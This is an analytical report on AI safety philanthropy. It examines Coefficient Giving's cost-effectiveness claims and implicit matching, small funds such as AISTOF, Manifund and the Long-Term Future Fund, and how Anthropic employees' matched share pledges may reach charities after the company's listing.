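A beginner can start with what Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us* calls a learning journey, which may be a reading list or several months of meetings with staff and outside experts. A donor who is ready to give can ask for a custom portfolio, a list of vetted grants that match their interests. Staff send recommendations monthly, quarterly or yearly, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*. It also mentions a private donor who chooses AI safety and farm animal grants one at a time. Donors can pay grantees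 directly or have Coefficient handle contracts, payments and reports. A grantee might wait most of a year for a donor who reviews proposals only once a year.

Coefficient's staff also find other donors to share the cost of a grant and help clients choose a legal vehicle for their giving. They can introduce clients who want a pooled fund to Longview or to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). These referrals help Coefficient's competitors, and they are another way that two organisations can both count the same gift.

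The team is small for the amount of money it may soon have to deal with. It grew from two people to ten in 2025 and serves donors to every cause. A 2026 job advert, which survives as Teal's *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, sought someone in the San Francisco Bay Area to find future major donors early and advise them on global catastrophic risks. Berger said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that he had "basically no idea" how much Anthropic's donors would give, because they are a collection of individuals.

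### Two to five times as cost-effective

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy told prospective donors that it could typically recommend AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI funding. This compares the recommended grants with the least valuable ones that Good Ventures still thinks worth making, not with its average grant. Open Philanthropy gave four reasons for the claim but no calculation.

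One reason was that Good Ventures declines some excellent opportunities, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. This was a real gap. An evaluator in the 2024 grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding:

- many right-leaning think tanks
- research on digital minds and other questions that would arise even if AI systems were safe
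- the rationality community around the web forum LessWrong
- outreach to high-school students.

Other groups could get only part of what they needed from Good Ventures, or none of it. Foundations can't pay for political campaigns. More than 20 think tanks outside the US may not have wanted to appear influenced by an American organisation. Technical safety research was probably short of money too, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire grantmakers for it.

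The evaluator guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field, so they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to win funding in that round. This is one person's estimate from one round, but it is the nearest thing to an outside check on Open Philanthropy's claim, and it supports the lower half of the range. For organisations that Good Ventures was willing to fund, the evaluator expected a new donor to do only "somewhat" better than Good Ventures.

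Open Philanthropy also argued that outside donors could correct its blind spots. It thought it "very likely" that it was missing valuable projects, and admitted it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. AISTOF was already funding some of that research. These blind spots are a good reason to give independently of Open Philanthropy, but much weaker evidence that the grants on its own list are unusually good, because its staff can't recommend projects they have overlooked or wrongly rejected.

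The weakest argument for the multiple is that AI safety as a whole was short of money. Open Philanthropy estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. But if the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' marginal grant is valuable too, so the multiple need not change. The climate comparison also quickly became outdated. AI safety funders hoped to give $1.85 billion in 2026, and the 2023 climate figures are only about five to eight times that amount.

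### The implicit match

The remaining reason is that many grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source. Suppose a policy group lets no funder supply more than half its budget and has $4 million from other donors. It can take only $4 million from Good Ventures, even if Good Ventures is willing to give $6 million. If a new donor gives $1 million, Good Ventures can add $1 million too, and the group's budget rises from $8 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy calls this an implicit match.

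Good Ventures could have spent its extra dollar elsewhere, so that dollar does not fully double the value of the new donor's gift. Let a dollar spent on Good Ventures' marginal grant be worth 1, and a dollar spent on the policy group be worth *v*. The donor's dollar brings two dollars to the group, worth 2*v*, and takes one dollar away from the marginal grant, so its net value is 2*v* − 1.

| Value of a dollar at the policy group (*v*) | Value of the two dollars | Value lost elsewhere | Net value of the donor's dollar |
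|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

If the policy group is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, the match adds nothing. The donor does twice as well as Good Ventures if the group is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and five times as well if it is three times as good. Those values of *v* happen to match the SFF evaluator's range of 1.5 to 3, but that evaluator was mostly describing groups Good Ventures would not fund, and donations to such groups can't bring in matching money from it.

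Stricter limits make the match smaller. If the group allows only a third of its budget to come from one source, each outside dollar lets Good Ventures add 50 cents, and a group three times as good as the marginal grant gives the donor a multiple of 4. There is no match if Good Ventures did not want to give more. A donor should ask Coefficient whether the grantee has reached its limit and how much Good Ventures would add.

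The formula may also undervalue the match when money is sitting unspent because staff haven't had time to grant it. Topping up a grantee that Coefficient has already vetted should take little staff time. If Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have sat in an account for a year, less value is lost by spending it on the policy group. If that loss is 0.5 instead of 1, the outside donor gets a multiple of 1.5 even when the group is no better than the marginal grant.

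### The claim at $1 billion a year

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. This growth has narrowed some of the funding gaps from 2024. Its giving to technical safety research, one of the fields the SFF evaluator thought short of money, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

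More money should also make Good Ventures' marginal grant less valuable, unless good new projects appear as fast as the budget grows. In global health, Coefficient's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) says that extra funding "naturally lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness" of GiveWell's grants, though Coefficient still expects GiveWell to find far more good opportunities than it can fund.

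This could raise Coefficient's multiple. Suppose a conservative think tank outside Good Ventures' scope produces 2 units of benefit per dollar, and Good Ventures' marginal grant falls from 1 unit to 0.5. The multiple rises from 2 to 4, although the think tank achieves the same as before. A donor deciding whether to give now or later, or whether to give to AI safety at all, would learn more from an estimate of what the grant itself will do.

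The implicit match has probably become less valuable as more funders have arrived. According to Manifund's figures, other funders gave about 40 cents for every dollar from Coefficient in 2025 and hoped to give about 85 cents in 2026. If they do, grantees that need a second funder should find one more easily. In May 2026, however, a Coefficient grantmaker replying to comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* wrote that money from other funders was still scarcer than Coefficient's own.

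A multiple of about 2 still looks plausible for a donor with a few million dollars who supports work Good Ventures won't fund, or a strong grantee that has reached its limit. A multiple of 5 requires a much better grantee, and Coefficient hasn't shown how often it finds one. The claim also can't hold for unlimited money. SFF gave away over $19 million in 2024, more than its target of $5 million to $15 million, and published a list of what it would have funded with another $5 million or $10 million. A few donors with Anthropic fortunes could pay for that list many times over and would then have to look for less neglected work.

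### One adviser's view of the field

Donors still have trouble telling which gaps are worth filling. In the comments on the hiring post, someone who has evaluated grants for SFF named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient needed more grantmakers when it could simply fund them. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that an organisation it likes may be short of money because

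- it wants a wider range of funders
- it would spend the extra money usefully, but not usefully enough to meet Coefficient's standard
- it has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-check every grantee every few months
- it is waiting in a queue because no one has had time to investigate.

An outside donor would want to treat these cases differently. Giving to an organisation in the queue could save it months of waiting, and giving to one that wants more funders might lead Good Ventures to fund it too. If Coefficient turned the project down on its merits, a donation may do less good than Good Ventures' marginal grant. The best argument for taking Coefficient's advice is that it knows which case applies and sees private information about grantees that most donors never will. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which explanation applied to each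 applicant, which would let other funders use that knowledge without becoming Coefficient's clients.

If dozens of new donors choose from the lists of the field's dominant grantmaker, a project its staff dislike has fewer other places to seek funding. A critic made a similar complaint about global health in *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a July 2026 forum post, arguing that Coefficient and GiveWell are the two largest players in effective altruism and are not independent of each other. The critic advised people giving millions to build up other organisations' capacity instead of adding to GiveWell's budget. AI safety donors have more reason to worry. Nobody can count averted catastrophes the way GiveWell can estimate malaria deaths, so a mistaken view may last a long time.

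Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is one possible example. Another commenter on the hiring post thought it looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Others may disagree, since OpenAI was then a little-known non-profit laboratory. But if twenty donors had followed the same advice, they would all have made the same bet, leaving less money in the field for anyone who thought it was a mistake.

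Donors who choose their own grants can reject Coefficient's recommendations, which protects them from some of its mistakes, but they can't choose a project that never reached its list. Coefficient seems to recognise this problem, since in October 2025 it welcomed Longview and AISTOF as advisers independent of it. But it helps fund Longview and other groups that advise donors, so a donor who wants a fully independent opinion may have to look further, especially if they are also uneasy about Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

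The SFF evaluator also thought that Open Philanthropy, being large and short of staff, could easily miss new projects that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything that had to happen fast. The evaluator suggested that smaller donors find and fund such projects first, then pass the best ones on to Open Philanthropy when they are ready to grow.

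## Smaller funds built to move quickly

JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in September 2023. It pools money from several donors to pay for urgent work that bigger funders might miss or reach too late, much as the SFF evaluator suggested smaller donors do. AISTOF has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's profile of the fund, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Manifund estimates AISTOF's staff at about one full-time person.

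### One grantmaker and a pool of donors

AISTOF works with people who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year, according to an unfinished profile by Manifund (2025), which has since marked it out of date. AISTOF has no application form. Zhang follows the field and approaches people who might need money, or they approach Zhang. The only obvious way for a researcher outside Zhang's network to seek funding is to post a proposal on Manifund, which Zhang may not read.

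Zhang also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme and can approve quick grants from SFF's money. These roles presumably help Zhang hear about projects early. They also give one person a say at several funders, so a project Zhang dislikes may lose more than one chance at funding.

AISTOF's easiest grants to trace are those it pays through its Manifund account. It made 17 of these in 2025, worth $1.75 million, and 28 in the first ten months of 2026, worth $2.77 million, or about $100,000 each. AISTOF has also supported Neuronpedia, which builds open tools for studying what happens inside AI models. Some of Zhang's grants are much smaller. Manifund's *JueYan*, the page for Zhang's personal account, lists $13,000 to help an American PhD student move to Britain for a temporary government job and $3,000 for another American researcher's visa fees, an amount a large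 foundation might exceed just in processing the grant.

AISTOF also contributed to the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The fund received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101 before choosing its first 60 grantees. AISTOF's money reaches researchers only after the Alignment Project has selected them, so the contribution is not really a fast grant. Nobody has published its size.

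The best evidence that AISTOF has been useful is that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, described itself in October 2025 as "playing catch-up" on technical safety research, some of which AISTOF was already funding. But AISTOF can't have filled much of the gap. Schmidt Sciences' undated biography *JueYan Zhang* puts AISTOF's total payments at a little over $7 million, while Open Philanthropy gave more than five times as much to technical safety in 2024 alone.

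The same biography says AISTOF had raised more than $10 million by then, which gives a conversion rate of about 70%. AISTOF doesn't publish a payout total to compare with the $30 million, so nobody can calculate a current rate. Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, gives an estimate of $47 million for AISTOF's total giving. That is more than 50% above the $30 million, so either AISTOF has raised far more than its profile suggests or the estimate is too high. Trace itemises only about $4 million (9%) of its estimate. AISTOF has granted $4.6 million through its Manifund account, so outsiders can probably see those grants and very little else.

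AISTOF hasn't published its decision times either. A single grantmaker with no committee can act fast, but applications can also pile up waiting for that person. If AISTOF gives away $40 million in 2026, as Manifund expects, Zhang will have to place about $770,000 a week, or nearly eight grants of $100,000. AISTOF is more likely making some much bigger grants elsewhere, or passing money to other funds.

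### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund is a website where people post proposals and anyone can read, discuss and fund them. Austin Chen, formerly of the prediction market Manifold, founded it in 2023. Donors gave about $5.9 million to 144 projects through it in 2025.

Some of this money comes from regrantors, people who know the field and receive a budget, often $100,000 or more, that they can grant without anyone else's agreement. When necessary, Manifund can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant, though it doesn't publish how often it moves that quickly.

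Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, since a specialist may already know two or three people who badly need money, while the professional has to work through a long list of candidates. But the advantage shrinks as the specialist's budget grows, so regranting has to expand mainly by adding people. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 would do this by giving 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start and 20 more $50,000 each.

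The share of money that became grants is unusually clear for the 2025 programme. Manifund's public ledger, *Where regrantors give*, shows 146 grants worth $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026, out of a budget of $2.1 million. That is about 95% of the budget in 15 months, or 89% of the $2.25 million that Manifund raised. A charge like the 5% that Manifund now asks donors to contribute to its running costs would explain most of the difference between the amount raised and the budget.

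The average regrant was under $14,000. Recipients included a researcher who needed $600 to present a poster in Tokyo, another who got $32,000 to change careers, and film-makers who got $100,000 for a feature about humanity gradually losing control to AI.

Regranting is supposed to bring in judgements that the big funders lack, but its record is mixed. Forethought got the most, $365,000 from five regrantors, or about 18% of the money, although Longview and Coefficient were already recommending it. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, got $135,000 from four regrantors. Two of them wrote that it struggles to get money from the usual funders, which fits the gaps that the SFF evaluator described. Two also attached notes about their connections to Lightcone. Such connections are hard to avoid in a field this small, but donors can read the notes on Manifund.

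Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that if the early grant had been an investor's stake, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget so far. But this figure depends on how much Coefficient paid, which may have little to do with how much the research improved safety. If Coefficient had given Resolution $80 million, the calculated return would be half as large for the same research. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that the regrantors backed Timaeus before anyone else did and that their public comments probably helped it raise money from SFF.

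The 2026 pitch describes six successes and no failures, so donors can't use it to estimate how often a regrant succeeds. They could learn more by picking twenty grants at random from the ledger and looking up what happened to each.

Manifund also houses grantmaking.ai, which ran a $1 million round in the summer of 2026. According to its transaction log, Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, 18 projects had received $557,800 within about 20 days of the first deposit, and eight more had offers worth $239,650. The full $1 million eventually went to 33 of the 581 projects that applied. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Coefficient, by contrast, had money that year that it needed more grantmakers to distribute.

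### How small the grants are

The table uses Manifund's figures for 2025. SFF's are recommendations, and AISTOF's cover only its Manifund account.

| Funder | Amount | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409.3M | 232 grants | $1.76M |
| SFF | $34.3M | 88 grants | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 projects | $370,000 |
| AISTOF | $1.75M | 17 grants | $103,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.16M | 20 grants | $58,000 |
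| Manifund | $5.9M | 144 projects | $41,000 |

An earlier edition of the bulletin reported 234 Manifund grants for the year, which would lower the average grant to about $25,000. Both counts may be right, because several regrantors often fund the same project.

Coefficient's average grant is about 43 times Manifund's. Giving away Coefficient's 2025 total in grants of Manifund's average size would mean finding and funding 10,000 projects. Small funds therefore can't distribute much of a fortune directly. Their main contribution may be to start organisations that can later use a million dollars.

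### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled fund run by EA Funds, which is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), made small grants to individuals and new projects for nine years. Bergal, Linchuan Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $12.16 million through 327 grants in the period to April 2023. The median applicant heard back in 29 days.

LTFF granted $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. During a merger with CEA that year, EA Funds warned that it wouldn't process requests made after 9 May until at least 1 August. LTFF closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million unspent, enough for roughly three years of grants at its 2025 rate.

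Before it closed, LTFF granted just under $35 million in total, about 90% of what it had received if we ignore running costs. That lifetime rate still looks good, but people who applied in the summer of 2025 fared worse than it suggests.

Caleb Parikh, LTFF's outgoing lead, explained the closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The grants Parikh was most excited about often went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, and these kinds of grants created the most legal risk for CEA. Over time, Parikh began to choose grants partly by how easily CEA could handle them. The fund's managers also had other work they thought mattered more.

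Parikh doubts that "evaluator hours" are the main obstacle to giving away billions well. Parikh thinks the field needs to get better at noticing overlooked ideas, which people who spend most of their time doing research or building organisations are better placed to do than full-time grantmakers. Coefficient took nearly the opposite view in its hiring post. LTFF's history partly supports both. Its part-time managers backed many projects before larger funders did, but a fund that receives hundreds of small applications a year also needs someone whose job is to answer them.

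EA Funds hired Lowe Lundin full-time to run the Transformative AI Fund, the successor to its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The new fund started in August 2026 with about $0.9 million of LTFF's money. By 1 November it had published no grants, so it has no public conversion rate yet. Giving What We Can says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it has not evaluated the new fund and won't carry over its 2023 decision to rely on LTFF, because the managers and remit have changed.

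LTFF's other $2.8 million is going to existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Evaluators rank projects, funders choose which evaluators to trust, and funders who want the same project split the cost. Lightcone Commons had not published a final total or a list of grantees by 1 November. One commenter on the closure announcement pointed out that many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

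### Speed, cost and checks

Few funders publish how long they take, and those that do measure different things.

| Funder | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, grants up to $20,000 | 5 days | Average time to a decision |
| BlueDot, career grants up to $200,000 | 12 days | Average time to a decision |
| Manifund regrants | Under a week | Recommendation to payment, when needed |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 21 days | Target for a first response |
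| LTFF, to April 2023 | 29 days | Median response |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6 to 8 weeks | Stated response time, currently longer |
| Coefficient, training and field-building | Up to 3 months | Promised time to a decision |
| AISTOF | None published | None |

Only the BlueDot and LTFF figures are based on what happened to actual applicants. Deciding quickly doesn't mean a fund will spend quickly. The Falcon Fund, which one of Manifund's regrantors launched in April 2026, aims to decide in about a week but had made only five grants, totaling $140,000, by late September.

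Costs are harder to compare because most of these funds publish no budget. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, Manifund's staffing estimates imply staff costs of about 1.5% of expected 2026 grants at Coefficient, 5% at Manifund and 0.5% at AISTOF. Lightcone Commons adds 5% to each grant, including 2% for its evaluators. AISTOF looks cheapest because it employs almost nobody, and Manifund's figure leaves out the time its regrantors spend. Choosing grants well matters more than these differences, since saving 1% on staff doesn't make up for wasting another 5% on poor grants.

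A regrantor can approve a grant without a second opinion, whereas Longview requires two members of its team to be enthusiastic. Manifund thinks committees discourage speculative grants, and it limits the damage from bad grants by capping each regrantor's budget. SFF has a similar but larger system, in which about 40 people can make fast Speculation Grants, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. SFF had already paid a Speculation Grant to the person whose recommendation it withdrew in October 2026. A slower process might have caught the offending statements before the payment if they had come to light in time.

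Publishing the reasons for grants is another check on a fund. Manifund does this far more than AISTOF, and LTFF falls in between. LTFF's public database leaves out roughly 123 grants worth $4.9 million, about 14% of its lifetime total, and it hasn't published a written payout report on any period after March 2024. Some secrecy is reasonable, since in the period to April 2023, 52 LTFF grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked for no public report.

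### Advisers for the new donors

Other organisations hope to advise people who are getting rich from AI. Counterfactual Capital announced itself in spring 2026 and plans to help individual donors fund work that large foundations avoid, such as lobbying. There seems to be no public record of a grant made on its advice. The Effective Institutions Project has at least one AI safety grantmaker, Tyler John, who has complained that good grants go unmade because the field has too few grantmakers. There seems to be no public total for the money the project has directed.

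The Astralis Foundation raised and deployed more than $30 million for more than 15 grantees in its first 18 months, according to an August 2026 job advert that Manifund found. That is an average of up to about $2 million per grantee, so Astralis isn't a small-grants fund. The advert also said Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year, but its goal for 2027 was $100 million "in grants". The different wording suggests that some of the 2026 money may not have reached grantees yet. Astralis publishes no totals on its site that would settle this.

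Astralis refuses money from AI company employees, so the largest group of new donors can't use its pooled fund. Manifund is seeking donations from these employees. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and it wants these regrantors to pay for part of their own regranting budgets in 2026 while it handles the payments and paperwork.

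## Anthropic employees' matched share donations

When Anthropic's employees donate shares to charity, the company adds shares of its own. About half the staff take part, according to Canelakes, and Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees when it listed. At the closing price on 23 November 2026, their pledges and the match would be worth about $70 billion, nearly 40 times what AI safety funders hoped to give that year. But the employees may prefer other causes, and many are still waiting for the lockup to end.

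### Two sets of terms

In its 2022 job adverts, Anthropic offered to match donated shares three to one, on up to half of an employee's stock. By early 2025 the offer to new recruits had fallen to a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. People who joined in 2024 or earlier kept the old terms.

Suppose two employees each have 10,000 shares and pledge as many as Anthropic will match. The table values each share at $83, the price at which Anthropic sold shares in its listing.

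| | Joined by the end of 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Shares added by Anthropic | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Total for charity | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Value of that total | $1.66M | $415,000 |
| Value of the shares the employee keeps | $415,000 | $622,500 |

The early hire raises four times as much for charity, because they can pledge twice as many shares and each one becomes four with the match instead of two. The real gap is probably wider, since early hires got their stock when Anthropic was worth far less, so many of them have a lot more of it.

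Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained the cut, but cost is an obvious reason. Under the old terms, it could owe 1.5 matching shares for every share it granted to an employee, six times the new maximum of 0.25. Extending the old offer to thousands of new staff would have been very expensive.

Anthropic's match is better for a donor than Coefficient Giving's implicit match, because it doesn't reduce Good Ventures' other grants. The matching shares come at the expense of Anthropic's shareholders, most of whom would not have given the money to charity. A three-to-one match therefore nearly quadruples the gift, whichever charity eventually gets it.

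Anthropic matches shares, so its contribution rises and falls in value with the employee's gift. If the share price fell from $83 to $41.50, the early hire's 20,000 shares would be worth $830,000. A charity that had budgeted for $1.66 million would lose half the value of both the original donation and the match.

### When the shares change hands

Employees can pledge shares long before they give them away. Once they transfer the shares to a charity, usually the sponsor of a donor-advised fund (DAF), they can't take them back.

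According to one unofficial estimate from spring 2026, about 99% of the shares intended for DAFs had not yet moved into them. Some outsiders thought that the early pledges were legally binding because the transfer had already happened, which seems to be wrong for most of the stock. An employee might still have a contractual duty to hand over the remaining shares, so a pledge isn't necessarily revocable just because DAFs don't own them yet. But a charity would be unwise to count on receiving the money, particularly if the employee hasn't chosen a recipient.

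The Associated Press named Daffy, an online service, as one of the DAF providers that Anthropic works with. Its chief executive, Adam Nash, expects people who work in AI to give more quickly than earlier donors because they already see the technology's effects. He said they "are giving now", which may be true, but he gave no figures.

The tax deduction and Anthropic's match both reward gifts to a DAF, but neither requires the DAF to pay out the money, so they do little to speed up grants to charities. If Anthropic added its shares only when the DAF paid a charity, employees would have a strong reason to choose charities sooner, although some might choose badly just to get the match.

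Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, Class N shares have the same rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy, except that they have no vote and generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party. A DAF sponsor should therefore be able to sell matching shares for about the same price as Class A shares once it is free to sell.

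Class N stock lets Anthropic give charities a large part of its value without giving them votes. Some charities have voting shares, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that two of them have given their votes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, through irrevocable proxies. These arrangements affect who controls Anthropic much more than what the charities' shares are worth.

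### Who pledged the $23 billion

On 19 November 2026, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matches. Both figures assume a price of about $95 a share and exclude the founders' separate pledge.

Dividing 53 by 23 gives an average match of about 2.3 to 1. If *x* is the fraction of the pledged stock that gets the three-to-one match, and the rest gets one to one, then:

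3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 2.3, so *x* = 0.65

About $15 billion of the $23 billion therefore came from people who joined by the end of 2024, and about $8 billion from later hires. The match adds $45 billion for the early staff and $8 billion for the later hires, so early staff account for $60 billion of the $76 billion total, or almost 80%. This calculation is informative only if TechCrunch estimated the match from real pledges. If it guessed how much stock would get each rate, the calculation just reproduces that guess.

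The split doesn't show that early staff were more generous, because the different matching limits could explain it. If the two groups owned equal amounts of stock and everyone pledged the maximum that Anthropic would match, early staff would pledge half of theirs and later staff a quarter. Two-thirds of the pledged stock would then come from early staff, which is close to the 65% above.

The better match for early staff may matter for AI safety. Many of Anthropic's early employees had ties to effective altruism, and the proportion has probably fallen as the company has grown. If so, the people who had the best match were also unusually likely to care about AI risk. But they may equally well favour global health or animal welfare, which the movement also supports, and no published figure shows how they plan to divide the money.

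If about 2,650 employees take part, the average pledge is almost $9 million, or $29 million with the match. A few very early employees must raise this average a lot. Still, many of the others could meet Coefficient's threshold of $250,000 a year, and quite a few could meet Longview's of $1 million. If every participant wanted Longview's help, each of its nine advisers would have nearly 300 clients.

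The amount pledged is far above what people expected only recently. A back-of-the-envelope forecast from early 2025, when investors were about to value Anthropic at $60 billion, assumed that:

- founders and employees owned 30% of the company
- half of that stock was already theirs to keep
- a fifth of them would donate
- those donors would give a fifth of their stock over four years.

That comes to $90 million a year before any match. Another forecaster guessed that the total would eventually be between $250 million and $1 billion, and objected that hardly anyone gives away half of what they own. Participation was about half instead of a fifth, and Anthropic listed at 25 times the $60 billion valuation. But the forecasters were predicting donations, and most of the $23 billion is still only pledged. The more pessimistic forecaster could still be right about how much employees give in the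 next few years.

The match also costs other shareholders a substantial amount. At $95 a share, $53 billion is about 560 million shares, or a little over 3% of the company.

### The plan to swap shares for cash

Before Anthropic went public, its employees could hold valuable shares but have little cash to donate. An early 2025 proposal for Manifund, the funding platform, would have let an outside donor with cash swap financial positions with an employee whose charitable wealth was in Anthropic shares.

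For example, an employee who wanted to give $100,000 to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, would donate $25,000 of stock to Manifund, and Anthropic would add $75,000 under the three-to-one match. An outside donor would put $100,000 of cash into Manifund. The two donors would then swap, so the employee could send the cash to MATS at once and the outside donor could decide where the shares' eventual value should go. If the shares rose fivefold by 2028, the outside donor would have $500,000 to give away.

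The employee had several reasons to accept. The stock might fall. Some projects needed money immediately, and in a few years there might be so much Anthropic money that another $100,000 would hardly matter. An employee who wanted to fund AI safety in 2025 might also worry that they would care more about other causes by 2028. The outside donor got a stake in a private company that they couldn't easily buy into, and would have more to give if Anthropic did well.

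The swap would have got more money to charities sooner only if the outside donor had been saving the $100,000 for later. If the donor had been about to give it to another AI safety group, the swap would only have moved the money from that group to MATS. The best partners for Anthropic's employees would have been donors who were happy to wait several more years.

The swap needed Anthropic's cooperation because employees' contracts generally stopped them from selling their shares or borrowing against them. By April 2025, the company wasn't very interested in the swap and was working on a different arrangement with DAFs.

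Donors could have made the same trade informally. An outside donor would let an employee choose some grants before the listing, and the employee would let the donor choose some afterwards. No court would enforce the employee's promise, and the two might disagree about what counts as a good grant by the time the employee could keep it.

Anthropic's value rose from $60 billion to $1.5 trillion, so the outside donor's $100,000 of shares might have been worth up to $2.5 million at the listing, before subtracting any loss to dilution as Anthropic issued new stock. Charities as a whole would have lost nothing from the trade, since the shares would still have been set aside for charity. The employee would have had far less to give in 2026, but MATS would have had its money more than a year earlier.

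### The February 2026 tender offer

Anthropic's tender offer of February 2026 let employees sell shares for cash. By one account, which draws partly on private information, staff sold about $5 billion of stock for themselves, with a limit of $10 million each before tax. They also told their donor-advised funds (DAFs) to sell $250 million of stock.

The employees apparently wanted their DAFs to sell more, but either Anthropic or the DAF provider changed the rules partway through and capped the total at $250 million. The cap is odd because buyers in the same offer, which allowed up to $6 billion of sales, reportedly struggled to find willing sellers. If these figures are right, the buyers could have taken roughly another $750 million of shares, some of them from DAFs.

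The cap greatly reduced how much charities could get in the spring of 2026. The $250 million was less than a twentieth of the money raised in the tender offer. Employees could also donate cash from their own sales, but they would have had to pay tax on it first and would have lost the match.

The delay has paid off financially so far. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, or about $22 a share based on the number of shares it reported in June. At that price, DAFs would have had to sell around 11 million shares to raise $250 million. The same shares would have sold for about $925 million at the listing price nine months later.

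A donor who sold in February gave up almost three-quarters of what the shares would have been worth in November. Whether that was a mistake depends on how the money was used in the meantime. A DAF's early grant may still have been the better choice if it went to a research group that would otherwise have closed, or that could use the extra months to train people before larger donations arrived. If the DAFs still held the $250 million in November and had kept it in cash, the donors missed the gain and no charity benefited from the early sale.

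### The listing and the lockup

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its marketed range of $70 to $78. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, and by 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64. Based on TechCrunch's estimates, employees' pledges and the match total about 800 million shares. Those shares were worth $89 billion at the opening price and $70 billion two trading days later. The $19 billion difference is about ten times what AI safety funders hoped to give in all of 2026.

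The 180-day lockup would last until about 17 May 2027 if it runs from the date of the prospectus. It could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The restriction on gifts matters as much as the one on sales, because employees can't start the next step until they can transfer their pledged shares to a DAF. DAFs that already hold shares may also have to wait.

According to one forecast made before the listing, large-scale giving by Anthropic's staff would begin three to nine months after it, between February and August 2027. The earlier half of that range now looks optimistic, because employees will have to transfer their shares, the DAF sponsors will have to sell them, and somebody will have to choose the charities. The last step can start before the others are finished, so an employee could spend the winter talking to advisers and have a list of grants ready for May.

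Selling everything at once may be difficult. The 800 million shares equal more than four-fifths of the number Anthropic sold in its listing, and employees will also want to sell some of the stock they keep. Even if only part of the pledged stock has reached DAFs by then, sponsors may prefer to spread sales over several months to avoid pushing the price down.

A DAF can sell its shares without making any grants, and there is a good argument for doing so soon. Much of the money that might one day fund AI safety is now in the stock of one company, Anthropic. Diversifying protects the field if Anthropic does badly and many donors become poorer together. Each remaining dollar would then do more good than it would if the company did well and the field had plenty of money.

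The argument against selling is that Anthropic's shares might keep rising. Employees who refused to sell in February thought so, and they were right. But an employee who keeps a lot of stock outside the DAF is already making that bet. Donors with short timelines have a further reason to sell, because they'd want cash ready when a good project turns up, and selling shares during a market slump could halve the grant.

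### What has reached charities

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much stock it had given. It made $540 million of charitable contributions in 2025. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that the accounts also show a non-cash expense of more than $660 million for the match between October 2025 and March 2026. The two periods overlap by three months, so adding the figures could count some gifts twice.

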